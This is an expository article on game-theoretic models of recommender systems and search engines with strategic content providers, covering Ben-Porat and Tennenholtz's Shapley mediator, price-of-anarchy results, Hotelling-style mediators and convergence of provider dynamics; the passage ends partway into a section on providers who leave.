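# Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz on recommender systems with strategic content providers

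## What the title refers to, and where the case for strategic providers was made

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a user, such as videos, news stories or advertisements. Engineers usually design it to predict how much each user would like each available item and show the best ones. Omer Ben-Porat and Moshe Tennenholtz, computer scientists at the Technion in Haifa, object that this treats the supply of items as fixed. The people who supply the items gain when users see them, so they notice what the system shows and adjust what they make. A designer who ignores this may build a system that chooses very well among the available items but leads providers to make worse ones.

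Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz made the case for treating content providers as strategic in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. A content provider is anyone who supplies items to a recommender and gains when users see them. A strategic provider chooses what to offer based on how the system recommends, in order to gain more exposure. In one of their examples, a provider on a news app picks the topic of its next story to suit how the app selects stories. If a rival then changes topic too, the first provider may want to change again.

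*Game-Theoretic Recommendations: Some Progress in an Uphill Battle* is an invited paper that Tennenholtz (2008) wrote alone for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. There is no record of a joint paper of that name by Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz at AAMAS 2018. The conference's *Accepted Papers* page for the 2018 blue-sky track lists six papers, none by either man, and Ben-Porat's publication list at the Technion shows no AAMAS paper that year.

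### Steering players without power over them

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of definite choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Tennenholtz thought in 2008 that this concept answered two practical questions poorly: how a player should choose an action in a given game, and how a mediator, who cannot enforce anything, can lead the players to a desired outcome.

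A player advised to choose an equilibrium action can only be sure it is a good choice if everyone else plays their part in the equilibrium too. Tennenholtz suggests choosing the action with the best worst case instead, and shows that in some games this gives up little of the equilibrium payoff. For example, when players choose between a fast and a slow server, and each server splits its capacity equally among its users, a player can guarantee 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff whatever the others do. He also suggests predicting an opponent's play from how that person and others behaved in other games. With data that included experiments on close to 100 people, this predicted better than the existing models of human play on every data set.

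The second question is the one that matters for recommenders, and he answers it with a small example. Two players each pick a server. A player alone on the fast server gets 6, and a player alone on the slow one gets 4. If both pick the same server, each gets half of that server's payoff. The table gives the payoffs, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 picks fast | Player 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
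| Player 1 picks fast | 3, 3 (with the promise: 13, 3) | 6, 4 |
| Player 1 picks slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 (with the promise: 2, 12) |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, with one player on each server, but the players have no way to tell which of them should take the fast one. If both choose it, they get 3 each. Suppose a mediator whom both trust promises 10 to player 1 if both choose the fast server, and 10 to player 2 if both choose the slow one. Player 1 now does better on the fast server whatever player 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and player 2 does better on the slow server whatever player 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). They therefore choose different servers, and the mediator pays nothing because neither condition is met.

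A mediator can use promises to get an outcome for free exactly when that outcome is already a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so free promises can only select among existing equilibria. For harder cases, Tennenholtz describes a mediator who plays for anyone who asks. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, this mediator cooperates for both if both sign up and defects for anyone who signs up alone. Signing up is then safe, and both players get the cooperative payoff.

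The 2008 paper's section on recommender systems is about trust among users. Some people in a network have voted for or against a product, and the system must advise the rest based on the votes of people they trust, directly or indirectly. Tennenholtz reports that no system can satisfy all of a short list of natural conditions at once. He also reports that a system based on random walks through the network gives participants no reason to misstate their opinions or links, but that a personalised version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking pages by their links, does give them a reason. The model has no strategic content providers, because nobody in it makes the product or alters it to win a recommendation.

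The mediator carried over to the later work in a changed role. There it is the recommender or search engine itself, seen as the rule that decides which provider's item each user sees. It doesn't pay anyone or sign anyone up, and it influences providers only through what it displays.

### How ranking by relevance can narrow the supply

Tennenholtz developed this idea for search engines before he and Ben-Porat applied it to recommender systems. Most search methods follow the probability ranking principle, the rule that a system should rank items from highest to lowest estimated relevance. This ranking provably serves users best if the relevance of one document doesn't depend on the others and all users value documents in the same way, but the proof applies to a fixed collection of documents.

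*Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2019), published in *Communications of the ACM*, explains to a general computing readership what goes wrong when the collection of content is not fixed in advance. It opens with a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*: after *US News* began ranking universities on 15 measured properties, universities changed their behaviour to suit the measures, and society was worse off. The article cites Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's NeurIPS paper. Its coauthor Oren Kurland works on information retrieval at the Technion.

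Their main example concerns a single web page. A provider writes a document that mixes common information with some that appears nowhere else, and she cares most about queries on the common part. For those queries, the search engine ranks her page lower because readers prefer a focused page to a mixed one. She therefore deletes the unique part, and her page rises in the ranking. Both decisions are reasonable, but anyone who later searches for the deleted information will find nothing. The example shows how ranking by relevance could reduce the information available, but not how much has actually been lost this way.

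The proofs behind it first appeared in *The probability ranking principle is not optimal in adversarial retrieval settings* (2015), by Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland. The same three gave the full treatment in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017). They measure the harm from selfish behaviour by the price of anarchy, which is the best attainable total welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that selfish behaviour does not reduce welfare, and a value of 2 means that it can reduce welfare to half the best attainable level. In their model only the top result counts, and a provider's payoff equals the document's value to the reader. The providers' total payoff is therefore also user welfare, the total satisfaction users get from what they are shown.

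In the simplest version, the probability ranking principle does as well as any other ranking rule. Suppose two-thirds of queries are about topic A and one-third are about topic B, and two providers each write about one topic. If both write about A, each ranks first for half of the A queries, which is 1/3 of all queries. Moving to B would also get a provider 1/3, so neither has a reason to move, and the B queries go unanswered. Only 2/3 of queries are answered when all of them could be, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that no other ranking rule achieves a lower one for this mix of queries.

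Suppose a provider can also cover both topics in one document, and a reader gets 0.9 from it instead of the 1 she gets from a focused page, because she has to pick out the part she wants. Under the probability ranking principle, no provider has a reason to write such a document. A provider who did would lose every A query to a focused rival and earn only 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 from B, less than the 1/3 from sharing A.

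If the search engine now puts the mixed document above the focused one on a random 40 per cent of A queries, the mixed document earns 0.9 × (1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3) = 0.54 against a rival who writes only about A. Against a rival who also covers both topics, it earns 0.45, while a focused page on A would earn 0.4. Both providers end up covering both topics, and the total rises from 2/3 to 0.9. People who search for A are slightly worse off, since they now get 0.9 instead of 1.

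Ben Basat and colleagues prove in general that, as the value of a mixed document approaches that of a focused one, a randomised rule can bring the price of anarchy arbitrarily close to 1, while under the probability ranking principle it stays at 1.5. If a mixed document is worth a third of a focused one or less, no rule improves on ranking by relevance.

Differences in skill produce a larger loss, and Tennenholtz and Kurland use a case of this kind to explain the result. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 51 queries about A and 49 about B. One author writes perfectly on both topics. The other writes almost as well on A (quality 0.95) but very badly on B (0.05). Ranking by quality gives the first author all the queries about A, so she writes about A, the slightly bigger topic. The second author can't win any of those queries, so he writes a bad page on B. The total quality readers get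 across all queries is 51 + 0.05 × 49, or about 53. If the authors had swapped topics, it would have been about 97.

A search engine can cause the swap by tossing a coin whenever two documents are nearly equal in quality. The second author then writes about A because there is a real chance of winning it. The first author now expects only half of the 51 from A, and so moves to B to get all 49.

The price of anarchy in these games can be arbitrarily close to 2 when documents are ranked by relevance. Ben Basat and colleagues show that, with two providers, a randomized rule keeps it at or below 1.683. They consider only rules that depend on the quality of documents on the query's topic. Without that restriction, a search engine could assign each provider a topic and give a low rank to any provider who wrote about something else.

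These are worst cases in very small games, most of them with two providers. They refute the idea that ranking by relevance is always best for users, which is all that Ben Basat and colleagues set out to do. They don't show how often a real search engine is in the bad case. The analysis also assumes that providers earn exactly what readers gain, which is plainly false for a page funded by advertising. Ben Basat and colleagues left the case where the two differ to later work.

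Search engines could reward variety directly, by marking down results that repeat those ranked above them. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) found problems with two standard methods for doing this. The first, xQuAD, favours documents that cover aspects of a query that the higher results have missed. If users' interests are spread evenly around a centre, every provider's best choice is the same middle-of-the-road document, whatever the others do, so the pages end up identical. The second, xMMR, penalises similarity itself and does keep documents distinct. With three providers, though, there may be no equilibrium, and then some provider always has a reason to rewrite. Reinman and colleagues also construct ranking rules that guarantee an equilibrium, but in general they cannot guarantee that its documents will be varied.

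For recommenders, Tennenholtz and Kurland rely on the NeurIPS paper. It shows that always recommending the most relevant item can lead providers to keep changing their content in response to one another without end. Its remedy, the Shapley mediator, is also a lottery among providers. As a practical argument for such lotteries, Tennenholtz and Kurland add that the randomised ranking rules from the search work need practically no extra resources to run.

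### What the 2019 article left open

*Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems* ends with a list of unsolved problems, while the short discussion in the NeurIPS paper covers only one extension, in which each provider offers several items aimed at different users.

Every equilibrium result assumes that providers see where their advantage lies and act on it. Tennenholtz and Kurland had some support for this from a ranking competition among students, who copied earlier winners much as the theory predicted. They still left for future work the question of how well their solutions hold up when people behave irrationally. (They write "users" at that point, but the passage is about providers.)

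Users can also be strategic. They may ignore a recommendation if they suspect it serves the system's own need to gather data. Tennenholtz and Kurland discuss strategic users separately from strategic providers and name the combination as an open problem. The combination matters because search engines treat clicks as evidence of relevance, so users help set the ranking that providers respond to. In a later survey, *Competitive Search* (2022), Kurland and Tennenholtz add that users may reword their queries when competition among providers makes the results worse. They again call for a model that includes both strategic users and strategic providers.

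The early proofs also assume that everyone knows a great deal. Providers know how often people ask about each topic, and the search engine knows for certain which documents are relevant. Tennenholtz and Kurland proposed Bayesian games instead, in which players hold probabilistic beliefs about what they cannot observe. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) cites a result that partly narrows this gap. It shows that when providers do not know what the ranker is looking for, and each tries to limit how much they could regret their choice afterwards, copying the previous winners is an equilibrium. The paper's own analysis, however, assumes a ranking rule that everyone knows. Reinman and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption and leave Bayesian games out of scope, arguing that guesswork by providers would blur the effect of the ranking rule they want to study. That is a fair reason for a theorist,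 but providers on the real Web do have to guess.

The last problem is evaluation. Researchers normally score a ranking method on a fixed collection of documents, but if the method changes what providers write, the collection will change too. Tennenholtz and Kurland want to score methods on the state that providers eventually settle into, which requires providers who actually respond to the new method over many rounds. They suspect that this difficulty is one of the main reasons researchers had done so little on competitive search beyond fighting spam. Search companies keep their query logs private, and even someone with access would struggle to separate the edits providers make to improve their ranking from other changes to web pages.

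## Proofs about equilibrium: a fair and stable recommender, and what it costs users

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz illustrate their 2018 model with a mobile app that carries advertisements, though the model fits any recommender that shows one item at a time. Each provider chooses one item to offer from a finite set. Each user has a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 for every item. When a user opens the app, the mediator either shows her one provider's item or leaves her with the app's plain content. A provider earns one unit whenever a user sees its item, whether or not she likes it, so its payoff is its expected number of displays.

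Each provider can offer only one item, or a limited number in an extension of the model. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper pointed out that if providers could submit everything they had, the mediator could pick the best item for each user, and providers would have no strategic choice left. The model therefore suits cases where making or promoting an item takes resources, so providers must choose which users to please.

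Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz want the mediator to treat providers fairly, which they define by four conditions:

- Null player: the mediator never shows a user an item that gives her zero satisfaction.
- Symmetry: if two items satisfy a user equally, she is equally likely to see either.
- User-independence: a user's chance of seeing each item depends only on her own satisfaction levels, whoever else uses the app.
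- Leader monotonicity: a user is more likely to see the item she likes best than any item she likes less.

They also want the mediator to be stable. Whatever the providers, items and users, the game must have a pure Nash equilibrium.

### Why a fair and stable recommender must sometimes show nothing

Their first theorem is that no mediator can be fair and stable if it always shows something. The proof uses a game with two providers, three users and three items, in which either provider can offer any item. The satisfaction levels below give one case of this game.

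| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Item B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Item C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Suppose one provider offers A and the other offers B. User 1 gets nothing from A and user 2 gets nothing from B, so the mediator must show B to user 1 and A to user 2. User 3 prefers B, so the mediator must show B to user 3 with probability above one half. The provider of B therefore expects more than 1.5 displays, and the provider of A expects fewer than 1.5.

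In the same way, C beats B and A beats C, as in rock-paper-scissors. If both providers offer the same item, each expects at most 1.5 displays. So some provider can always gain by switching to the item that beats its rival's, and the game has no equilibrium. Tossing a fair coin for the contested user would end this cycle of switching, but leader monotonicity rules that out.

The theorem covers mediators that always show the best match, which is the probability ranking principle applied to a single slot, and mediators that show items in proportion to satisfaction. The same argument works if the mediator shows something with any fixed probability, say 70 per cent. To avoid the result, a mediator must make the chance of showing anything depend on how good the items are.

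### The Shapley mediator

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz use the Shapley value to set the probability of showing each item. The Shapley value divides a joint gain among the members of a group according to how much each adds on joining, averaged over all orders of joining. For a given user, they define the worth of a group of providers as her satisfaction with the best item in the group. The Shapley mediator shows her each item with a probability equal to its provider's Shapley value.

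Suppose a user gets 0.8 from one provider's item and 0.9 from another's. If the 0.8 provider joins first, it contributes 0.8 and the other adds 0.1. If the 0.9 provider joins first, it contributes 0.9 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, their contributions are 0.4 and 0.5. The recommender therefore shows her the weaker item with probability 0.4, the better one with probability 0.5, and nothing with probability 0.1.

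There is a general formula. Sort the N satisfaction levels from lowest to highest as s₁, s₂, …, with s₀ = 0. The mediator shows the item in position k with probability

(s₁ − s₀)/N + (s₂ − s₁)/(N − 1) + … + (sₖ − sₖ₋₁)/(N − k + 1).

Each term is a slice of satisfaction, divided equally among the items good enough to reach it. This leads to a very short algorithm. The mediator draws a random threshold between 0 and 1. If no item reaches the threshold, it shows nothing. Otherwise, it picks one of the items that do, each with equal probability. The running time grows in proportion to the number of providers, whereas computing a Shapley value generally means going through every possible group of providers.

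Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz use an example with three users to compare this with showing the best match. Provider 1 can offer item 1 or item 2, and provider 2 has only item 3.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Item 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Item 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the mediator shows each user the best match, provider 1 offers item 1, because it narrowly wins users 2 and 3, while item 2 would win only user 3. User welfare is then 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2, whereas it would have been 2.6 with item 2.

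Under the Shapley mediator, a narrow win earns little. Item 1 would bring provider 1 only 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.7 expected displays, and item 2 brings 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.85 = 1.6. Provider 1 therefore offers item 2, with these results:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing item 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Chance of seeing item 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Chance of seeing nothing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
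| Expected satisfaction | 0.77 | 0.605 | 0.77 |

User welfare is 2.145, slightly higher than the 2 under the best-match rule. User 3 gains 0.57, while users 1 and 2 lose 0.13 and 0.295. The mediator leads provider 1 to offer the better item, but most of the possible gain is lost because users often see the weaker item or nothing.

The main stability result is that every game under the Shapley mediator is an exact potential game. In such a game, each combination of offered items can be assigned a number so that, when one provider switches items, the number changes by exactly as much as that provider's payoff. In better-response dynamics, one provider at a time switches to an item that earns it more, so the number rises with every switch. Because there are finitely many combinations, the switching must end, and it can end only at a pure Nash equilibrium.

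In the rock-paper-scissors game, for instance, a provider offering A against B now expects exactly one display, and so does its rival. Switching to C would still give the first provider one display, and copying its rival would give it 0.6, so neither provider has a reason to change its content.

The same NeurIPS reviewer wasn't convinced that equilibrium matters here. News stories and advertisements come and go, and a user's interest in a topic changes even within a day, so providers may never play the same game often enough to reach an equilibrium. This objection is fair for the paper's examples but weaker for choices that change more slowly, such as which subject a channel covers.

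Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also prove that the Shapley mediator is the only fair and stable one that meets a condition they call efficiency, which requires the chance that a user is shown any item at all to equal her satisfaction with the best item on offer. Without the stability requirement, it would not be the only one. A mediator that showed the best match with a probability equal to the user's satisfaction with it, and otherwise showed nothing, would also be fair and efficient, but the providers in the rock-paper-scissors game would keep changing their content in response to each other.

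For providers, the price of anarchy under the Shapley mediator is at most (2N − 1)/N with N providers, where welfare means the total number of expected displays. The bound is 1.5 for two providers and stays below 2 for any number. The worst case for two providers has two users, each with a favourite item worth 1 to her and nothing to the other user, and a compromise item worth 2/3 to both. If both providers offer the compromise, each expects 2/3 of a display, and switching to a favourite would earn the same 2/3. Both offering the compromise is therefore an equilibrium, with 4/3 expected displays in total when 2 were possible. Showing the best match fills every slot whatever providers offer, so this bound gives the Shapley mediator no advantage over it.

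### What the lottery costs users

The main weakness of the Shapley mediator is that user welfare can be arbitrarily far below the best attainable level, which Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove. Suppose there is one user and one provider, whose only item is worth 0.01 to her, and the plain content is worth nothing. The mediator shows the item 1 per cent of the time, so she expects 0.0001, a hundredth of the 0.01 she could have had. This ratio grows without limit as the item's value approaches zero. Another NeurIPS reviewer called the unbounded loss "practically quite unsatisfactory".

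They reply that showing the best match is no better in the worst case. Suppose a provider can offer an item worth 1 to one user and 0 to another, or an item worth 0.02 to both. Its rival has an item worth 0.01 to both. If the mediator shows the best match, the provider chooses the second item, because it is shown to both users instead of one. User welfare falls from 1.01 to 0.04, and shrinking the values 0.02 and 0.01 makes the ratio between the two welfare levels arbitrarily large.

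The reply is correct, but the two worst cases are very different. In the second game, the provider would keep the excellent item under the Shapley mediator, which earns it 0.995 expected displays against 0.03 for the poor one, and user welfare would be about 0.995. In the first game, the best-match rule is ideal. That rule fails when providers can gain by replacing good items with mediocre ones, while the Shapley mediator fails when everything on offer is weak, even if nobody behaves strategically. A designer would need to know which problem the platform has.

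The efficiency condition causes part of the loss, and a designer could relax it. For example, the mediator could take the square root of every satisfaction level before comparing it with the threshold. The proofs of fairness and stability would still hold, and an item with a satisfaction level of 0.01 would appear 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. But the mediator would then favour good items over mediocre ones less strongly, which would weaken the incentive to make good ones.

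Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz get a better guarantee when users are happiest seeing no item, as when an advertisement interrupts an app. If seeing no item is worth 1 to every user, user welfare under the Shapley mediator is at least a quarter of the best possible. Their numerical calculations, for up to 50,000 providers, reduce this factor from 4 to 1.76. A bad item does little harm in this setting because the mediator seldom shows it, while the loss under the best-match rule still has no limit.

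So the case for the Shapley mediator depends heavily on what a user gets when the mediator shows nothing. A driver's assistant can leave the map on the screen, and a news app can leave out an advertisement, but an empty slot in a search engine or a video feed is worth close to nothing.

A later approach fills the slot with something else. In *Content Creation with Spillovers*, Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) give each provider a fixed maximum share of users' attention and multiply it by the quality of the provider's work. A provider with a maximum share of 0.3 and a quality of 0.5 gets 0.15. The other 0.15 goes to baseline or AI-generated filler, so no rival gains from the shortfall. They prove that an equilibrium always exists, and that one equilibrium is at least as good as any other for every provider and for total quality. In general, choosing the shares that maximise total quality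 is computationally hard, even approximately. Their welfare measure adds up the quality of what providers make but leaves out what users get from the filler, so a designer can't use it to judge whether filler is much better than an empty slot.

A platform can also pay providers, and the payments need not match how often it shows their content. In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) prove that the Shapley mediator belongs to a wider class of reward rules that all produce potential games. The platform can choose a rule from this class whose potential equals the measure of welfare it wants to raise. Any change of content that benefits the provider making it then raises welfare too. The best equilibrium gives the highest attainable welfare, though providers may settle at a worse one.

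Yao and colleagues also show how more familiar payment schemes can reduce welfare. If better content always raises the total a platform pays out, providers can crowd into the majority's favourite topic. In some natural cases, every equilibrium then loses at least 1/K of the best attainable welfare, where K is the length of the recommended list. Their rules avoid this by cutting total pay on a topic once crowding starts to harm welfare.

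### Starting from user welfare

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz took up user welfare directly in *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* (Ben-Porat, Goren and colleagues, 2018), written with two colleagues at the Technion and presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2019. They note that the Shapley mediator came from conditions on fairness to providers, with no condition on user welfare. They look for a mediator that always recommends something and makes user welfare as high as possible in equilibrium.

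They build on a model that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1929. Two bloggers each choose a point on a line from 0 to 1, which might stand for the mix of news and longer articles in a blog. Users' tastes are spread evenly along the line, and the system sends each user to the nearest blog. They measure users' loss as the average distance between a user's taste and the blog that user gets.

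The best positions for users are 1/4 and 3/4, where the average distance from a user to the nearest blog is 1/8. But if the blogger at 1/4 moves to the middle, her share of users rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. In the only equilibrium, both bloggers are in the middle with identical blogs, and the average distance doubles to 1/4.

A mediator could prevent this by assigning each provider a position and sending no users to anyone who disobeys. The best positions would then be the only equilibrium. But users could suffer if providers failed to comply for reasons outside the model, such as limits on what they can write. Suppose one of four providers is exactly at its assigned point of 1/8 and the other three are slightly off theirs. The mediator would send every user to the first provider, and the average distance would rise from about 0.06 to 0.39.

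Ben-Porat and colleagues measure this danger by the intervention cost, which is the most a mediator can increase the average distance compared with sending everyone to the nearest provider, over all positions providers might take.

Their limited-intervention mediator punishes much less. With four providers, the best positions are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, which leave three gaps. If a user's taste falls in a gap, the mediator ignores providers inside that gap and sends her to the nearest one outside it. Providers on the edge count as outside. If all the outside providers are on one side, there is a small probability that it sends her to a random provider instead. If every provider is inside the same gap, it sends each user to her nearest provider.

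In their example, the four providers are at 1/16, 4/16, 10/16 and 12/16. A user at 3/16 is closest to the provider at 4/16, but that provider is in the same gap as she is, so the mediator sends her to the provider at 1/16. Leaving aside the small random share, the provider at 4/16 gets only about 6 per cent of users. It would get about 28 per cent by moving to the edge of the gap at 6/16, which is one of the best positions.

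With three or more providers, the only equilibrium is for them to occupy the best positions, though any provider can take any of those positions. Once they are there, every user gets the nearest provider, so the mediator no longer interferes. The table compares the three approaches for four providers.

| | Average distance in equilibrium | Intervention cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send users to the nearest provider | 0.125 | 0 |
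| Assign positions | 0.0625 | at least 0.328 |
| Limited-intervention mediator | 0.0625 | 0.25 to 0.281 |

The difference in intervention cost is modest here but grows with the number of providers. With 20 providers, the intervention cost is about 0.09 for the limited-intervention mediator and at least 0.46 for assigned positions.

This mediator achieves stability and always shows the user something, but it breaks leader monotonicity, since a user in a gap may have no chance of seeing the provider closest to her taste. It also fails with two providers, because both may settle at 1/4, where the average distance is 5/16, which is worse than Hotelling's result. Breaking ties in favour of a named provider would fix this, but Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that no mediator that treats the two providers alike can make the best positions the only equilibrium.

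The line model also leaves out that real items differ in many ways at once and that some are better than others. Every user judges an item only by its distance from her taste, and providers can move anywhere without penalty. Ben-Porat and colleagues extend the mediator to unevenly spread users, and it still produces a single equilibrium, but not generally the best one for users. Even with evenly spread users and four providers, the extended version gives an average distance of about 0.109, not far below the 0.125 from nearest matching.

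Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, drop the line model and reach a much more optimistic conclusion about ranking by relevance. In their model, the system shows each user the K most relevant items, and she picks one with some randomness. Providers earn in proportion to her satisfaction, rather than per display as in both earlier papers. The price of anarchy is then at most 1 plus a term that shrinks like 1/log K. This bound holds even if providers never reach an equilibrium, as long as they learn well enough from experience that no single fixed choice would have earned them clearly more on average.

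Both changes are realistic for platforms that show lists and share revenue according to engagement. But part of the guarantee comes from how Yao and colleagues measure satisfaction. Even if all K items are irrelevant to a user, she gains from being able to pick whichever suits her mood, and this gain grows with K. A longer list therefore brings the measured loss closer to zero partly because the content itself matters less.

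## Proofs about change: whether providers settle, leave or turn to generative AI

An equilibrium is of little use to a designer unless providers reach it. Under the Shapley mediator, they always do. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018) prove in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, presented at AAAI in 2019, that providers also reach an equilibrium under ordinary ranking by relevance, in a model of web search. The result counts in favour of the probability ranking principle, which the earlier papers had mostly criticised.

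In the model, each provider writes one document on one topic, and the quality it can achieve varies by topic. A known share of users asks about each topic. The search engine shows a user only the best document on her topic and breaks ties at random. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with two providers and three topics.

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
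| Provider 1's quality | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Provider 2's quality | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If providers want as many displays as possible, their payoffs are as follows, with provider 1's first.

| | Provider 2 on topic 1 | Provider 2 on topic 2 | Provider 2 on topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 on topic 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| Provider 1 on topic 2 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.2 |
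| Provider 1 on topic 3 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0 |

If both start on topic 2, they tie and get 0.15 each. Provider 2 then moves to topic 1, where it gets 0.5. Provider 1 now has topic 2 to itself and gets 0.3, more than it could get on either of the other topics, so both stay. Every other starting point leads to the same equilibrium.

A provider's payoff may instead be proportional to displays times quality, for example when users click more often on better documents. Provider 1 then prefers topic 3, where its payoff is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, to topic 2, where it is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The providers still settle, now on topics 3 and 1, and user welfare is 0.61 instead of 0.57.

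The proof rules out cycles. There are finitely many combinations of topics, so providers who never settled would have to return to an earlier combination. On the most popular topic, a provider whose document is the sole best gets all the users and can't do better on another topic. The best quality on that topic therefore never falls, and it can't rise during a cycle either, because a cycle ends where it began. A longer version of this argument covers the other topics.

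During a cycle, then, only the number of providers tied for best on each topic can change. Ben-Porat and colleagues score each topic by dividing its share of users by one more than the smallest number of providers who tie there during the cycle. Whenever a provider joins a topic, some provider must at some point leave that topic for one with a strictly higher score. Following these moves would give an endless chain of rising scores, which is impossible with a finite number of topics.

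Under many other rules, providers may never settle. Suppose the search engine picks a document on the user's topic with probability proportional to its quality, or to the exponential of its quality (the softmax rule, common in machine learning). Ben-Porat and colleagues construct games with four providers and three topics in which providers who want their documents displayed can cycle for ever. Picking a document on the topic entirely at random leads providers to settle, but gives them no reason to write well.

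### Why this does not contradict the 2018 theorem

The proof of the 2018 impossibility theorem uses a game in which providers keep switching when the recommender shows each user the best match. The two results are compatible because the models differ in how an item gets displayed.

In the 2018 rock-paper-scissors game, each item appeals to two of the three users, so its earnings depend on which item the rival offers. In the 2019 model, a document appeals only to users interested in its topic. It gets all of those users, an equal share or none, and a rival who writes about another topic does not affect it.

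Ben-Porat and colleagues point out another difference between the models, which is that the 2018 mediator may show nothing, an outcome they consider highly unlikely in search. This doesn't explain the cycle, because when the two providers in the 2018 game offer different items, the best-match rule shows every user something and one provider still gains by switching. The convergence theorem therefore suits narrow documents on separate topics, but does not guarantee convergence for, say, videos that each appeal to several audiences.

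### How long providers take to settle

*Content Provider Dynamics and Coordination in Recommendation Ecosystems* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, NeurIPS 2020) extends the theorem to settings where a reader may be worth a different amount to each provider on each topic. Better-response dynamics still always reach a pure Nash equilibrium if a better document on a topic never earns less per reader than a worse one. Without that condition, providers may cycle.

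Providers may also take an extremely long time to settle. With P providers and T topics, some sequences of profitable switches last at least ((T − 2)/P + 1)^P steps. For 20 providers and 22 topics, that is 2²⁰, or more than a million.

A small case with three providers and five equally popular topics shows how this happens. The providers are equally good on topic 1, but on every other topic provider 3 is better than provider 2, which is better than provider 1. Provider 1 moves through the topics, gaining a little each time, until provider 2 takes over its current topic. Provider 1 then earns nothing, so it goes back to topic 1 and starts again. Provider 3 does the same to provider 2, much as each wheel of a mileage counter turns only after the one beside it has gone all the way round. The providers still haven't settled after 48 switches.

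A platform could avoid the wait by computing an equilibrium and suggesting topics to providers. Ben-Porat and colleagues propose an algorithm that opens one place at a time, on the topic with the highest payoff given the places already open. It then lists the unassigned providers who are best at that topic as candidates. Once a group of places has exactly as many candidates as places, the algorithm assigns those providers and closes those topics. Its running time grows at most in proportion to P^2.5 × T.

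The resulting equilibrium may still be bad for users. In one of Ben-Porat and colleagues' examples, 60 per cent of users want topic 1 and 40 per cent want topic 2. Provider 1 could write a perfect document on topic 1, but each reader of it is worth only a third as much to the provider as a reader on topic 2. Provider 1 would earn 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 on topic 1, the same as it earns by sharing topic 2 with provider 2. Both providers writing about topic 2 is therefore an equilibrium, with user welfare of 0.13. If provider 1 switches to topic 1, the result is also an equilibrium, but user welfare is 0.73. In other games, the ratio of user welfare between the best and worst equilibria can be arbitrarily large. Ben-Porat and colleagues leave open how to compute the best one.

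### The reviewers' objection

In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published, the referees found the proofs sound where they checked them, but two questioned the assumptions about behaviour. One asked why providers would settle on a single topic when they could write about several and see how each did against the competition, and thought a repeated game, with providers who learn from their results, might be more natural. The other objected that better-response dynamics require providers to know a lot about demand and earnings, and called the exponential running time "expected, and somewhat meaningless". The authors' reply persuaded neither of them. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance on the strength of the theory, but also found the reply unsatisfactory and urged the authors to justify their restrictions better in the paper.

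The published paper only briefly discusses what players know. Ben-Porat and colleagues write that better-response dynamics assume very little about this, and they list learning from experience as a natural extension. They expect incomplete information to make the problems worse.

The objection weakens the result about speed more than the one about convergence. Convergence holds for any order of moves and any profitable switch, so it also covers providers who always choose their best option. The million-step sequence requires a particular, unlucky order. The 2019 paper had already described a class of games in which providers who want displays settle quickly. If there are as many providers as topics, with no ties in quality or popularity, and providers take turns choosing their best topic, the number of switches grows at most with the square of the number of providers.

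Neither theorem covers a provider who experiments with several topics at once. Yao and colleagues later proved a bound for recommended lists that allows for providers who learn by trial and error, but it limits the loss of welfare and doesn't show that these providers settle.

### Providers who leave

All these models have a fixed set of providers, but a blogger who can't cover her costs may stop writing. Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023), in *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, study a recommender that must keep useful providers from leaving while it is still learning what users like. An earlier simulation study that Ben-Porat coauthored assumed that the system already knew users' tastes.

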